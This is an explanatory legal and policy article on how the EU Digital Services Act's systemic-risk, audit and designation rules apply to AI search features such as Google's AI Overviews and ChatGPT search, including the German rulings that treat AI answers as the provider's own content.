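# How the EU Digital Services Act's systemic risk rules apply to generative search assistants

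## The Digital Services Act and AI answers in search

The Digital Services Act (DSA), formally Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, sets out the European Union's duties for online intermediaries, the companies that carry, store or help people find information supplied by others. Its heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Providers of these services must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, pay for a yearly independent audit, and give researchers access to data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them and can fine them.

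The Commission proposed the law in December 2020, and it entered into force on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Search engines then mostly returned lists of links. Many now also write answers, and the same rules apply to those answers.

### How an AI answer is produced

A generative search assistant is a service or feature that answers queries in text written by a language model using web search results. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Connecting the model to a search engine lets it draw on pages retrieved moments earlier, rather than only on what it learned in training.

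Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the links in Google Search, are the best-documented European case, because Italy's communications authority, AGCOM, questioned Google about them. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026) describes roughly the following process. When a user types a query, Google first determines whether to show an overview, based on the user's region, account type and age, and on whether the result would meet Google's standards of relevance and quality. The system then retrieves material from Google's web index and from its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Gemini, Google's language model, uses that material to write a short text, which the page shows with links to the selected sources. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Google told AGCOM that its existing ranking systems choose the sources, without a separate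 algorithm.

When someone asks a conventional search engine when postal votes must arrive, it ranks pages, perhaps with the electoral office first and a newspaper second, and the user opens one and reads what its publisher wrote. The search engine may rank the pages poorly, but it doesn't write the text on them. A generative assistant gives the user a single date. That date may be wrong because the assistant retrieved a genuine page about the previous election, or because the model garbled a correct page and produced a date that no source contains. Users can check the date by following the links.

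Publishers and Google disagree about whether users follow the links in AI answers. FIEG, the Italian newspaper publishers' federation, argued in a complaint to AGCOM that a search engine should send people to the sites that produce content, not replace them. AGCOM accepted data from the complaining side, supplied by FIEG and a federation of Catholic weeklies, as showing that AI summaries make visits to the original sites significantly less likely. Google answered that the features still direct "valuable and qualified traffic" to publishers.

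Google also runs AI Mode, a conversational search page, and describes both AI Mode and AI Overviews as features of Google Search, not separate services. According to FIEG, AI Overviews reached Italy, Germany, Spain and several other EU countries in March 2025. Microsoft has offered AI-written answers in Bing since 2023, first as Bing Chat and later as Copilot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a chatbot and added a search feature in October 2024. ChatGPT answers some prompts from the model alone and others after searching the web. According to OpenAI, the search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU a year after launch, a figure that Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites in arguing for its designation.

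### The tiers of the DSA

Duties under the DSA accumulate as a service does more with other people's content, and then again as it grows.

| Tier | Typical services | Articles | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intermediaries | Internet access, caching | 11–15 | Contact point, clear terms, transparency reports |
| Hosting services | Cloud storage, web hosting | 16–18 | A way to report illegal content |
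| Online platforms | Social networks | 19–28 | Complaint handling, labelled advertising, protection of minors |
| Marketplaces | Shops with third-party traders | 29–32 | Checks on traders' identity |
| Very large platforms and search engines | Facebook, Google Search | 33–43 | Risk assessment, audit, data access |

Under the DSA, an online platform stores information for its users and spreads it to the public at their request. A search engine as such does neither, so most of the duties in the middle of the table do not apply to it. The rules on manipulative interface design (Article 25), on explaining recommender systems (Article 27) and on minors (Article 28) bind "providers of online platforms" and do not mention search engines. This boundary is open to argument, because Article 38, which does cover search engines, begins "in addition to the requirements set out in Article 27", and AGCOM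 cited Article 27 when it referred Google's AI features to the Commission. Still, most of the DSA's power over AI answers depends on the top tier, so a small AI search service has few duties under the law, even if its answers are bad.

Entry to that tier depends on the number of users. The threshold is 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population (Peers, 2026), and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more. The reasoning is that a fault in a service used by one person in ten can disturb an election or a public health campaign, while the same fault in a small service cannot. The threshold is therefore based on exposure and does not take into account the capability of the underlying AI model.

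Providers publish their EU user numbers at least every six months. If a number reaches the threshold, the Commission designates the service as a very large online platform (VLOP) or a very large online search engine (VLOSE), and the extra duties begin four months after it notifies the provider. A service loses its designation only after a full year below the threshold. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* puts the total at 28 designated services. The three search engines are Google Search, with 364 million average monthly users, ChatGPT, with 159.1 million, and Bing, with 119 million, according to provider-reported figures in the European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated on 6 November 2026.

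### One compliance year

The cycle starts with a risk assessment, which the DSA leaves to the provider (European Union, 2022). Under Article 34, the provider must identify and analyse the systemic risks arising from its service's design, functioning or use, from illegal content to harm to elections, fundamental rights or health. The first assessment is due on the day the duties begin, and another is due at least once a year after that. A provider must also carry out an assessment before it deploys any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. A search company that plans to put AI-written answers above its links must therefore make the first judgement on whether the launch is likely to have such an impact.

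Article 35 then requires the provider to mitigate the risks it has found with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, taking into account how those measures affect fundamental rights. The options include redesigning the interface, testing and adapting algorithms, changing the terms of use and giving users more information. For AI answers, the provider could withhold the overview on certain topics or display source links more prominently. The DSA sets no accuracy threshold for such answers. The provider can choose which measures to take but must be able to justify its choice.

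Article 41 requires the company to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations. The head of compliance reports directly to the management body and can be removed only with its approval. The management body must review the company's risk strategies at least once a year.

The independent audit under Article 37 is the first outside check in the cycle. The provider hires and pays the auditor, and the article contains several safeguards against the obvious conflict:

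- The auditor may not have sold the provider related non-audit services in the preceding 12 months, and must not do so for 12 months afterwards.
- The same firm may not audit a provider for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee may not depend on the result.

The provider must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor then issues an opinion on compliance, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed audit rules. It requires auditors to reach "reasonable" assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence that they have not missed a misstatement. If they cannot examine some element, they must explain why.

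Any audit opinion other than a positive one comes with recommendations. The provider has one month to adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do. It may decline a recommendation, but it must give reasons and describe any alternative steps it has taken to address the failure.

Under Article 42, the provider must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, together with the results of the risk assessment, the mitigation measures and the audit implementation report. It may cut confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public versions, but the Commission and the national authority receive the complete texts and the reasons for each cut.

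This order of events causes a long delay. According to EU Reporter, the first audits are due 16 months after designation, and providers then have three months to publish. ChatGPT was designated on 31 August 2026, so its publication deadline would be about the end of March 2028. OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by January 2027, but the public may have to wait more than a year to read it, and the product will probably have changed several times by then. The Commission can demand the supporting documents without waiting for publication, and providers must keep them for at least three years.

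Other duties run alongside the cycle:

- **Recommender systems (Article 38).** Providers that use them must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user.
- **Advertising (Article 39).** Providers that show advertisements must keep a public, searchable archive of them until a year after each one last appeared. Vermeulen, in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, points out that this now applies to OpenAI, which must also cover its advertising system in its risk assessment.
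- **Crises (Article 36).** In a serious threat to public security or public health, the Commission can require a provider to assess its contribution to the threat and act on it. The provider still picks the specific measures.
- **Supervisory fee (Article 43).** Designated services pay for their own supervision, up to 0.05% of the provider's worldwide annual net income.

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from providers. They can ask a provider directly for data that is already public on its interface. For non-public data, they need approval as vetted researchers, which requires a university or similar affiliation, independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding and adequate data security. In both cases, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU. Article 40 is the only part of the regime that lets people hired by neither the company nor the regulator test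 the company's account of itself.

### Supervision and fines

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority responsible for applying the DSA. The coordinator in the country where a provider has its main EU establishment has a larger role than the others. For Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, that country is Ireland. The Irish coordinator receives their reports and makes the final decision when researchers apply for non-public data from any of the three search engines.

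Only the Commission can enforce the top-tier duties. A coordinator that suspects a breach can ask the Commission to examine it under Article 65. AGCOM did this over Google's AI features in April 2026, after its German counterpart, the Bundesnetzagentur, had made a similar request. The Commission must assess the matter but may conclude that no investigation is warranted.

The enforcement chapter of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives the Commission its powers. The Commission can request information, inspect premises, and order a provider to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain them. If the Commission opens formal proceedings, the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission may accept and make binding. Otherwise, the Commission sends preliminary findings, hears the provider's response, and may adopt a non-compliance decision.

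The maximum fine for an intentional or negligent breach of the DSA is 6% of the provider's total worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is 1% for failures to cooperate, such as supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company can be fined for a misleading reply even if the Commission requested the information by simple letter, but for not replying only if the Commission made the request by formal decision. To force compliance with a decision, the Commission can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

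Fines have stayed far below these limits in absolute terms. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of €6 billion. By early November 2026, the European Commission had listed three DSA fines, all against platforms: €120 million for X, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress. The Commission had sent Google Search and Bing several requests for information each but had not opened formal proceedings against either.

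### Timeline

- **25 April 2023:** In the European Commission's *Commission designates first set of Very Large Online Platforms and Search Engines* (2023), Google Search and Bing appear alongside 17 platforms.
- **Late August 2023:** The duties begin for this first group, and its first risk assessments fall due.
- **17 February 2024:** Deadline for member states to establish their Digital Services Coordinators.
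- **March and May 2024:** The Commission asks Google and Microsoft about generative AI risks in their search engines, then sends Microsoft a further request about Bing.
- **Late 2024:** Nineteen providers publish the first round of audit reports, by the count in the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).
- **March 2025:** AI Overviews arrives in Italy, Germany and other EU countries.
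- **29 April 2026:** AGCOM refers AI Overviews and AI Mode to the Commission.
- **31 August 2026:** ChatGPT becomes the third designated search engine, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.
- **January 2027:** OpenAI must comply with the top-tier duties for ChatGPT.

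## Which AI services count as search engines

The top-tier duties for search engines apply to an AI service only if it is an "online search engine" in the first place. Article 3(j) of the DSA defines that term, without mentioning language models. In the text that Pinsent Masons reproduces, a service has to meet four conditions:

- It is "an intermediary service".
- Users can enter queries "on any subject", as "a keyword, voice request, phrase or other input".
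- The queries serve to search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in a particular language.
- It "returns results in any format" in which users can find information related to their request.

### An AI answer against the four conditions

The query condition is easy to meet. A question typed into ChatGPT is a query, just as keywords typed into Bing are, and "other input" could include a photograph.

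The condition about websites excludes narrow assistants, such as a chatbot that searches only one shop's catalogue. A general assistant connected to the web has a much better claim to be a search engine, although its coverage has gaps. ChatGPT's search feature, for example, relies on outside search providers and on content that partners supply directly, and website owners can opt out of it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that these gaps don't matter, because the definition includes the words "in principle" and no search engine covers everything. They note that Google indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

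The phrase "in any format" matters most for AI answers. A paragraph of prose is a format, so a service can meet this condition without showing a list of links. Lorente and Gardhouse find support in a recital of the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems. The recital describes a chatbot that searches the web and merges what it finds into a single output as one way of providing a search engine. People also use ChatGPT to reach websites, as they do with a conventional search engine. The two researchers cite a Similarweb count showing that ChatGPT sent users to news sites 25 million times between January and May 2025, up from 1 million a year earlier.

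The last and hardest of the four terms is "intermediary". The DSA covers three kinds of intermediary service: those that merely carry information, those that cache it (store it briefly to speed up delivery), and those that host it at a user's request. It does not specify which kind a search engine is. During the negotiations, the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to list search engines separately and give them the liability protection of caching services, but the final law left this out. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that search engines are hosts because they store users' queries to improve and personalise results. This argument is a little strained, since people type queries to get answers and few are asking the search engine to store them.

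This gap in the law existed before AI answers, and it did not stop the Commission from designating Google Search and Bing in 2023. The problem is harder for generative assistants because it is unclear whether a company can be an intermediary for sentences its own model wrote. German courts and regulators took up that question in 2026.

### Two ways in

An AI service can come under the top-tier duties as part of a search engine that the Commission has already designated. Google describes AI Overviews and AI Mode as features of Google Search, and on that description the existing duties cover both. Because Google Search already satisfies Article 3(j), nobody has to count the features' users separately or decide whether an AI summary alone would qualify. The Commission took this view in October 2025, when it said that AI models could fall under the DSA if a company integrated them into a designated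 service, according to Stieffatre in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. The same reasoning applies to platforms, so the duties on the social network X also cover its built-in chatbot, Grok.

A standalone assistant needs its own designation, so it must reach the user threshold and the Commission must decide that it is a search engine.

The two routes differ greatly in speed. The top-tier duties applied to AI Overviews from its first day in the EU, but they will not apply to ChatGPT's search feature until January 2027, more than two years after its launch. Both products search the web and write up the results, but until then their obligations are very different, mainly because AI Overviews is part of an older service.

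### Counting ChatGPT's users

Search engine providers must publish their EU user numbers even if those numbers are far below the threshold, and OpenAI has done so for ChatGPT search since the feature began. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports the first two counts. The latest count, on OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is higher than the 159.1 million in the Commission's list.

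| Reporting period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| As of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The feature went from just under the threshold to well over twice that level in a single reporting period. Its figure is now 185.6 million, about four times the threshold.

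All these figures leave out people who use ChatGPT without searching the web. Whether to count these people is disputed. Article 3(q) defines an active user of a search engine as someone who submits a query and sees information that the service has indexed and presented on its interface. A person who asks ChatGPT to shorten a cover letter doesn't obviously fit this definition. Lorente and Gardhouse would still count every ChatGPT user. They point out that all users have access to search, and that the system itself determines when to run a search, which it does for about 46% of prompts. A user may therefore ask two similar questions and use the search engine for only one of them.

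This argument is somewhat persuasive for people who sometimes trigger a search, but a monthly count already includes anyone who does so once. Accepting it would add only people who go a month without triggering a search, and they are the hardest to describe as users of a search engine.

The dispute did not affect whether ChatGPT met the threshold from September 2025, because its search users alone were enough. It might have mattered in early 2025, when ChatGPT had 41.3 million search users and an unknown number of other users. It could also decide the outcome for a chatbot with 60 million EU users, of whom 30 million use its search feature.

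### How the Commission reached its decision

OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million in October 2025. A Commission spokesperson said officials were assessing it and considering "whether further clarifications are needed". Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* described the difficulty at the time as deciding whether to treat the search feature as a distinct service or as part of the chatbot.

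On 2 February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told members of the European Parliament in writing that the Commission aimed to finish its assessment of ChatGPT in the first quarter of the year. A Commission source gave Stieffatre an early version of the reasoning, which was that ChatGPT is like a search engine because "it can redirect you to a website, if you request it". The Commission did not reach a decision that quarter. On 27 April OpenAI reported about 159 million users, and *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the case.

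The European Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, more than ten months after the first figure above the threshold. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, notes that this was the first designation of an AI chatbot. In its announcement, the Commission described ChatGPT as an AI system that can respond to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concluded that it is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". It did not specify what the other part of the hybrid is or which duties apply to that part. By 4 September, the Commission had not published the full decision, and experts were complaining that they could not tell precisely what OpenAI had to do.

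The decision is addressed to OpenAI Ireland Limited, which must comply by January 2027. According to Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine, both of the Brussels agency AWO, the Commission and OpenAI, in its own transparency reports, had already treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general search engine duties since 2024. The designation adds the top-tier duties and lets the Commission investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system".

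OpenAI does not appear to have contested the decision. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reported no public challenge on the day of the announcement, and no court action was publicly known by early December 2026. A company has two months and ten days from notification to bring a case before the EU's General Court, so the deadline passed in November, though a case filed near the deadline could take some weeks to become public. Other companies, including Amazon and Zalando, have challenged their designations in court. OpenAI would find it hard to dispute its own numbers, so it would probably have to contest the classification.

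### Search engine, platform or both

Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi made the fullest public argument for the search engine label before the decision, on Verfassungsblog in February 2026. They read Article 3(j) as defining a search engine by function, so that a service qualifies if it takes questions and returns information from across the web, however it presents the results. They also pointed to the Commission's December 2025 decision fining X, which used a "functional approach" to decide who counts as a provider. No court had yet interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI, so their argument was partly a prediction of how the law would develop.

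Their economic argument is legally weaker. Under Article 33, designation depends on the type of service and its number of users, and the provider identifies systemic risks afterwards. They write that chatbots take readers away from publishers, citing research in which chatbot users clicked through to websites 95.7% less often than users of traditional search. They treat this harm as evidence for the search engine classification because they think designation depends on identifying systemic risks. Lost traffic may well belong in OpenAI's risk assessment, but it does not determine whether a service is a search engine.

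Lorente and Gardhouse agree that ChatGPT is a search engine and argue that part of it is also an online platform. They accept that ChatGPT's answers don't make it a platform, because a platform stores and spreads content that its users supply. Ordinary prompts don't make it one either, because ChatGPT stores them but doesn't publish them. Even a conversation shared by link does not appear in a public directory.

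Their case for the platform label rests on custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users build by adding their own instructions and files. The creator can list one publicly for any registered user to find and use, which looks much like user content on any other platform. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people in the EU use custom GPTs, so outsiders cannot tell whether this part of the service would reach 45 million users and qualify as a very large platform.

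The label matters because the platform rules on manipulative design and on minors apply even to services with well under 45 million users. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, those rules already bind OpenAI for custom GPTs, though not for the rest of ChatGPT. Their view gets a little support from OpenAI's statement that it provides its form for reporting illegal content "pursuant to Article 16", which applies to hosting services. OpenAI may only be acting cautiously, though, and its statement is not an admission about who is responsible for the model's answers.

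There is also an argument that the platform label would have benefited OpenAI. Platforms generally have a "safe harbour" from liability for what their users post, as long as they meet certain conditions. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* contends that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are other people's content, which OpenAI merely hosts. That would follow if the Commission had applied the label to the answers, but not from the narrower proposal about custom GPTs, under which only the creator's instructions and files count as hosted material. The protection also depends on who supplied a particular piece of information, so a company can have it for only part of a service.

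### Is ordinary chat a "related system"?

The Commission designated "ChatGPT", but based its decision on user numbers for ChatGPT search. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini, a law scholar at Tilburg University, notes this mismatch and asks whether the Commission will apply the DSA to the search features or to the whole service.

The Next Web's summary of Politico's reporting suggests that the DSA probably covers, for example, a request to name the candidates in a local election. It may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for, even though misinformation is at least as likely to appear there. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, objected that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She was particularly worried about emotional dependency and addictive design,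 which arise mostly in long conversations.

Vermeulen and Lemoine offer two arguments for including ChatGPT's chat function in the risk assessment. Article 34 requires a provider to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and they think there is a case that the chat function is such a system. Even if it is not, they argue, Article 34 still covers the underlying model, because how OpenAI trains and tunes it affects which sources ChatGPT selects, how it ranks them and what it tells users about them.

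The second argument is safer but covers less. The same model writes ChatGPT's answers whether or not it has searched the web, so OpenAI can hardly assess the search answers without assessing the model. But on this reading, OpenAI has to assess the model only for its effect on search answers. If a teenager talks to ChatGPT every night about feeling lonely and never triggers a search, those conversations are covered only if chat itself is a related system.

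The DSA's wording allows this, because it doesn't limit "related systems" to those that help produce search results. Search and chat also appear in the same ChatGPT window, often in the same conversation. The Commission listed users' "physical and mental well-being" among the risks that OpenAI must assess, and Bassini expects that it could require emergency mechanisms in the app for people in immediate danger. Such mechanisms would make little sense if they stopped working whenever the model answered without a search.

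Precedent is less helpful. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated as a whole app because of its social networking component, not its messaging service. This shows that one function can bring a mixed service into the top tier, but not that the top-tier duties then extend to all its other functions. The Commission's first formal request for information to OpenAI may give a better indication, since it will show whether the Commission's questions cover chat.

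### The provider's own content

The main objection to treating generative assistants as search engines is that they are not intermediaries, because they compose their own sentences rather than handle information that comes from somebody else. Bassini describes a fine line between compiling other people's content and editorial activity. João Pedro Quintais, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, told Politico that ChatGPT combines the functions of a search engine and a platform with something closer to a publisher of its own content. The DSA has no category for this publisher-like function.

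In 2026 a German court and Germany's media regulators both decided that AI answers are the provider's own content.

A publishing house and one of its subsidiaries sued Google after its AI Overviews falsely described the publisher as running subscription scams and operating under changing names. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I granted an interim injunction and held Google directly liable (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims. According to the headnotes published by the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern (2026), AI overviews are the search engine operator's own content, so the DSA's liability protections do not apply to them.

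PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the court's reasons. The overviews use their own wording, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them like ordinary search results would leave victims of invented claims without a remedy. Someone defamed by a page that a search engine links to can pursue whoever wrote it, but when the claim originates with the model, the injured person can pursue only the provider.

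The ground that an AI answer uses its own words is the broadest. Nearly every AI answer does, so this ground would make providers responsible for almost everything their assistants write, including an accurate summary of a false article. The other two grounds fit invented claims best. A higher court could uphold the result on those narrower grounds without deciding whether providers are liable for faithful summaries. Google has said it will appeal, and the ruling is an interim one from a court of first instance. German courts also have not settled on a single approach. The law firm SKW Schwarz finds that the Munich court and a second German court that ruled on AI output approached the question differently.

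In mid-January 2026 the media authorities of Berlin-Brandenburg and North Rhine-Westphalia opened proceedings against Google and Perplexity, a company that runs an AI search engine. Google disputed their jurisdiction and, according to heise online's *AI Overviews*, referred them to the European Commission and the Irish data protection authority. The ZAK, the joint licensing and supervision body of the German state media authorities, issued the decisions in July. Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision assessment of Perplexity's AI chatbot* (2026) dates the Perplexity decision to 14 July.

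The ZAK classified both companies as content providers. It reasoned that the DSA protects services that pass on third-party content and that AI answers are not third-party content. It also found that an AI service acts as a media intermediary, a category in German media law, when it selects and places links to other people's work, because this affects whether users find that work. According to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*, the ZAK found that Google had broken transparency rules and had discriminated against other providers by placing its own summaries above links to journalism. It found that Perplexity had failed to name a representative in Germany and to make the required disclosures. The decisions took effect at once, and each company had a month to appeal.

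The ZAK's chairman, Thorsten Schmiege, has been more cautious about AI services in general. In *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen*, published in Politik & Kultur, he says regulators must examine case by case whether the rules for intermediaries or those for content providers apply, which depends on how each service uses AI. *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion by Oster and Busch (2026) for the media authorities, recommends giving AI search engines a separate category in German media law.

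### What the German rulings mean for systemic risk duties

The DSA's structure suggests that the systemic risk duties apply to Google's AI answers even if those answers are Google's own content and Google is arguably not an intermediary for them. The DSA sets out its liability protections in one chapter and its duties to assess and reduce risk in another. A court applying the protections asks who is responsible for a particular statement, whereas the risk duties attach to a designated service and cover its design and functioning as a whole.

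A company can also be an intermediary for only some of its activities. Amazon's marketplace is a designated platform even though Amazon sells its own goods there alongside those of outside traders. The ZAK reasoned similarly when it treated one AI service as a content provider for its text and a media intermediary for its links.

The objection is therefore weak against AI Overviews. The designated service is Google Search, which still ranks and links to other people's pages, and the overview is part of that service. Losing the liability protection for the overview's text does not change the search engine's classification. If anything, the Munich case adds to what Google has to assess, because Article 34 lists the "dissemination" of illegal content as a systemic risk and a court has now found that an AI overview can itself be unlawful. One could still argue over whether text generated for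 a single user counts as dissemination.

ChatGPT's status as an intermediary is more open to challenge because it has no conventional results page around the generated answer. The case for that status depends on the searching, selecting and linking ChatGPT does while producing the answer. The Commission evidently considers that sufficient. The EU courts have not yet ruled on this, and the German decisions don't bind them or the Commission.

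If OpenAI tried to escape the designation by arguing that ChatGPT is not an intermediary, it would have to say that the answers are its own content, and claimants could quote that against it in every defamation case. Google has the opposite incentive. The more its overviews resemble search results, the better its chances of keeping the liability protection, and the more clearly the overviews belong to a service the Commission supervises. Google referred the German regulators to Brussels when it replied to them, which is consistent with that position.

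The German rulings also let a publisher defamed by an AI overview get an injunction within months, without showing any risk to society. The systemic risk duties offer no such remedy. Articles 34 and 35 concern how a provider manages risks across its service, so the same false answer does not by itself prove that Google has breached either one. A provider with a sound risk assessment can still lose a defamation case in Munich.

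### Services that stay outside

A chatbot that cannot search the web is the clearest case of a service outside the definition. Article 3(j) refers to searches of websites, and such a chatbot doesn't search any. Its text is also most clearly the provider's own content. Lorente and Gardhouse would still include it, because it serves the same need as a search engine and because research suggests that models look up many facts internally in a way that resembles consulting an index. They warn against an "overly formalist view of search". Ordinary chat in ChatGPT is more likely to be covered, since it shares a service with a search function.

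Other assistants search the web but are not on the Commission's list of designated search engines. One is Google's Gemini chatbot, which shares its name with Google's language model. When the model writes an AI Overview, the duties for Google Search apply, but the chatbot has no top-tier duties of its own, even if a user asks it the same question and receives much the same answer.

Perplexity arguably fits Article 3(j) better than ChatGPT does, since answering questions from web sources is its main business, but it is not on the list either. For now it is subject to the DSA's general duties and supervised by national authorities such as the ZAK, which didn't need to establish that it had 45 million users before acting. The Commission can designate a service once its reported user numbers reach the threshold, but the provider has to report them first. A company that doesn't regard its assistant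 as a search engine might not publish a count, and the Commission would then have to request one.

Microsoft's Copilot shows that a service can move in or out of the rules' scope without much change in what it does. Bing's designation covered the assistant until October 2024, when Microsoft split the consumer version of Copilot from Bing. The AI answers that remain in Bing are still covered. The separate Copilot is not on the Commission's list, and its users do not count towards a threshold that Bing has already passed. To cover it again, the Commission would have to designate Copilot separately or show that it is a "related system" of Bing. The coverage of ordinary chat in ChatGPT depends on the same untested phrase.

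## How a risk assessment of an AI search feature works

Article 34 lists the kinds of harm a top-tier service must look for and the parts of the service it must examine, but it gives no formula for measuring the harms. Two companies with almost identical AI summaries could therefore both follow it and still produce assessments that can't be compared.

### The four groups of risk

Article 34(1) of the Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the EU, sorts systemic risks into four groups. The right-hand column adds examples for AI answers.

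| Point | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Dissemination of illegal content | A summary sends users to a shop selling counterfeit medicine |
| (b) | Harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination, media pluralism, children's rights and consumer protection | Readers stop reaching small newspapers |
| (c) | Harm to civic discourse, elections and public security | A summary gives the wrong voting deadline |
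| (d) | Harm to public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being, and harm related to gender-based violence | A summary gives the wrong dose of a drug |

For points (b) to (d), the provider must consider "actual or foreseeable" effects, so it must treat false voting information as a risk even if it hasn't yet harmed an election.

Most wrong AI answers are legal. Recital 84, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, extends the assessment to lawful information that contributes to the risks, particularly misleading content. But it focuses on people who use a service to spread such content. When a model summarises an accurate page incorrectly, nobody intended to mislead. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD of the reports that providers published in November 2025, found that providers still framed threats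 to civic discourse mainly around "bad actors". An assessment that assumes a bad actor could miss unintended errors, the most common fault in AI summaries.

### Looking for causes

Under Article 34(2), the provider must examine whether five parts of its operation make any of these risks worse or better. For an AI search feature they would include roughly the following:

- Algorithmic systems: the ranking that picks the sources, the rule that decides when a summary appears, and the language model itself.
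- Content moderation: the filters that block certain answers, and the handling of complaints.
- Terms and conditions: Google told AGCOM that its general terms apply to AI Overviews, together with a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI.
- Advertising: how the provider selects advertisements and places them around an answer.
- Data practices: the use of people's search history to personalise answers, and of publishers' pages to write them.

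How a feature reaches its users also matters. AGCOM objected that users don't choose AI Overviews, because the summaries appear in ordinary search without an opt-in. Their mistakes therefore reach many more people than wanted an AI answer.

The provider must also analyse deliberate manipulation. In conventional search, a propagandist tries to push a page up the rankings. With an AI answer, the propagandist may only need the system to retrieve the page and the model to repeat it. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this using false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. A company that offers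 both a chatbot and a summary therefore can't assume that test results for one apply to the other.

Article 34(2) also requires the assessment to consider regional and linguistic differences. Summaries may work well in English but rely on thin or outdated sources in Maltese, and an EU-wide average would hide the difference.

### Before the launch

Article 34 of the DSA requires a provider to assess a new function before launch only if it is likely to have a "critical impact" on systemic risks, a term the DSA doesn't define. Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a think tank's policy brief, describes the duty more broadly, as requiring Google to assess risks to media pluralism before it launches new features.

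Putting AI-written text above the links for millions of people would seem to require a risk assessment before launch on almost any reading of the rules, because it changes what users read first and introduces errors that no source contains. A cosmetic change, such as a new font for the results page, would not require one.

Model upgrades are harder to classify. Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 behind AI Overviews between October 2025 and February 2026. In a test run before and after the change, correct answers became more common, but the linked pages supported them less often. The feature looked the same to users, so a provider could argue that it had deployed no new "functionality". That argument is weak in substance because the model writes every answer, but the rule's wording does not rule it out.

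The provider does not need permission to launch. Under Recital 93, it should send each risk assessment report to the authorities once the report is complete, but the DSA sets no waiting period. If the provider decides that a launch does not meet the "critical" threshold, it has no pre-launch report to send, and outsiders have little to challenge.

### Scoring a risk

Providers must consider the severity and probability of each risk. Recital 79 suggests asking how many people the harm could affect, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation.

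Companies usually turn this into a calculation from corporate risk management. X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023), for instance, has separate chapters on the risk environment and controls, on governance and on methodology. The usual calculation has three steps:

1. Rate the severity and probability of a harm as if the company had no safeguards, and combine the two ratings. The result is the inherent risk.
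2. Rate how well the existing safeguards, or controls, work.
3. Reduce the inherent risk accordingly. What is left is the residual risk, and if it is too high, the company adds measures.

Suppose a company rates the risk of false voting information in its search assistant's answers at 4 out of 5 for severity and 4 out of 5 for probability. Multiplying the two gives an inherent risk of 16 out of 25. The company believes its election filter stops three-quarters of these false answers, so it records a residual risk of 4. If the filter stops only half of them, the residual risk should be 8. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether the company measured the filter's effectiveness or guessed it.

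Multiplying ratings also gives some very different problems the same score. A catastrophe that almost never happens and a trivial error that happens constantly both score 5.

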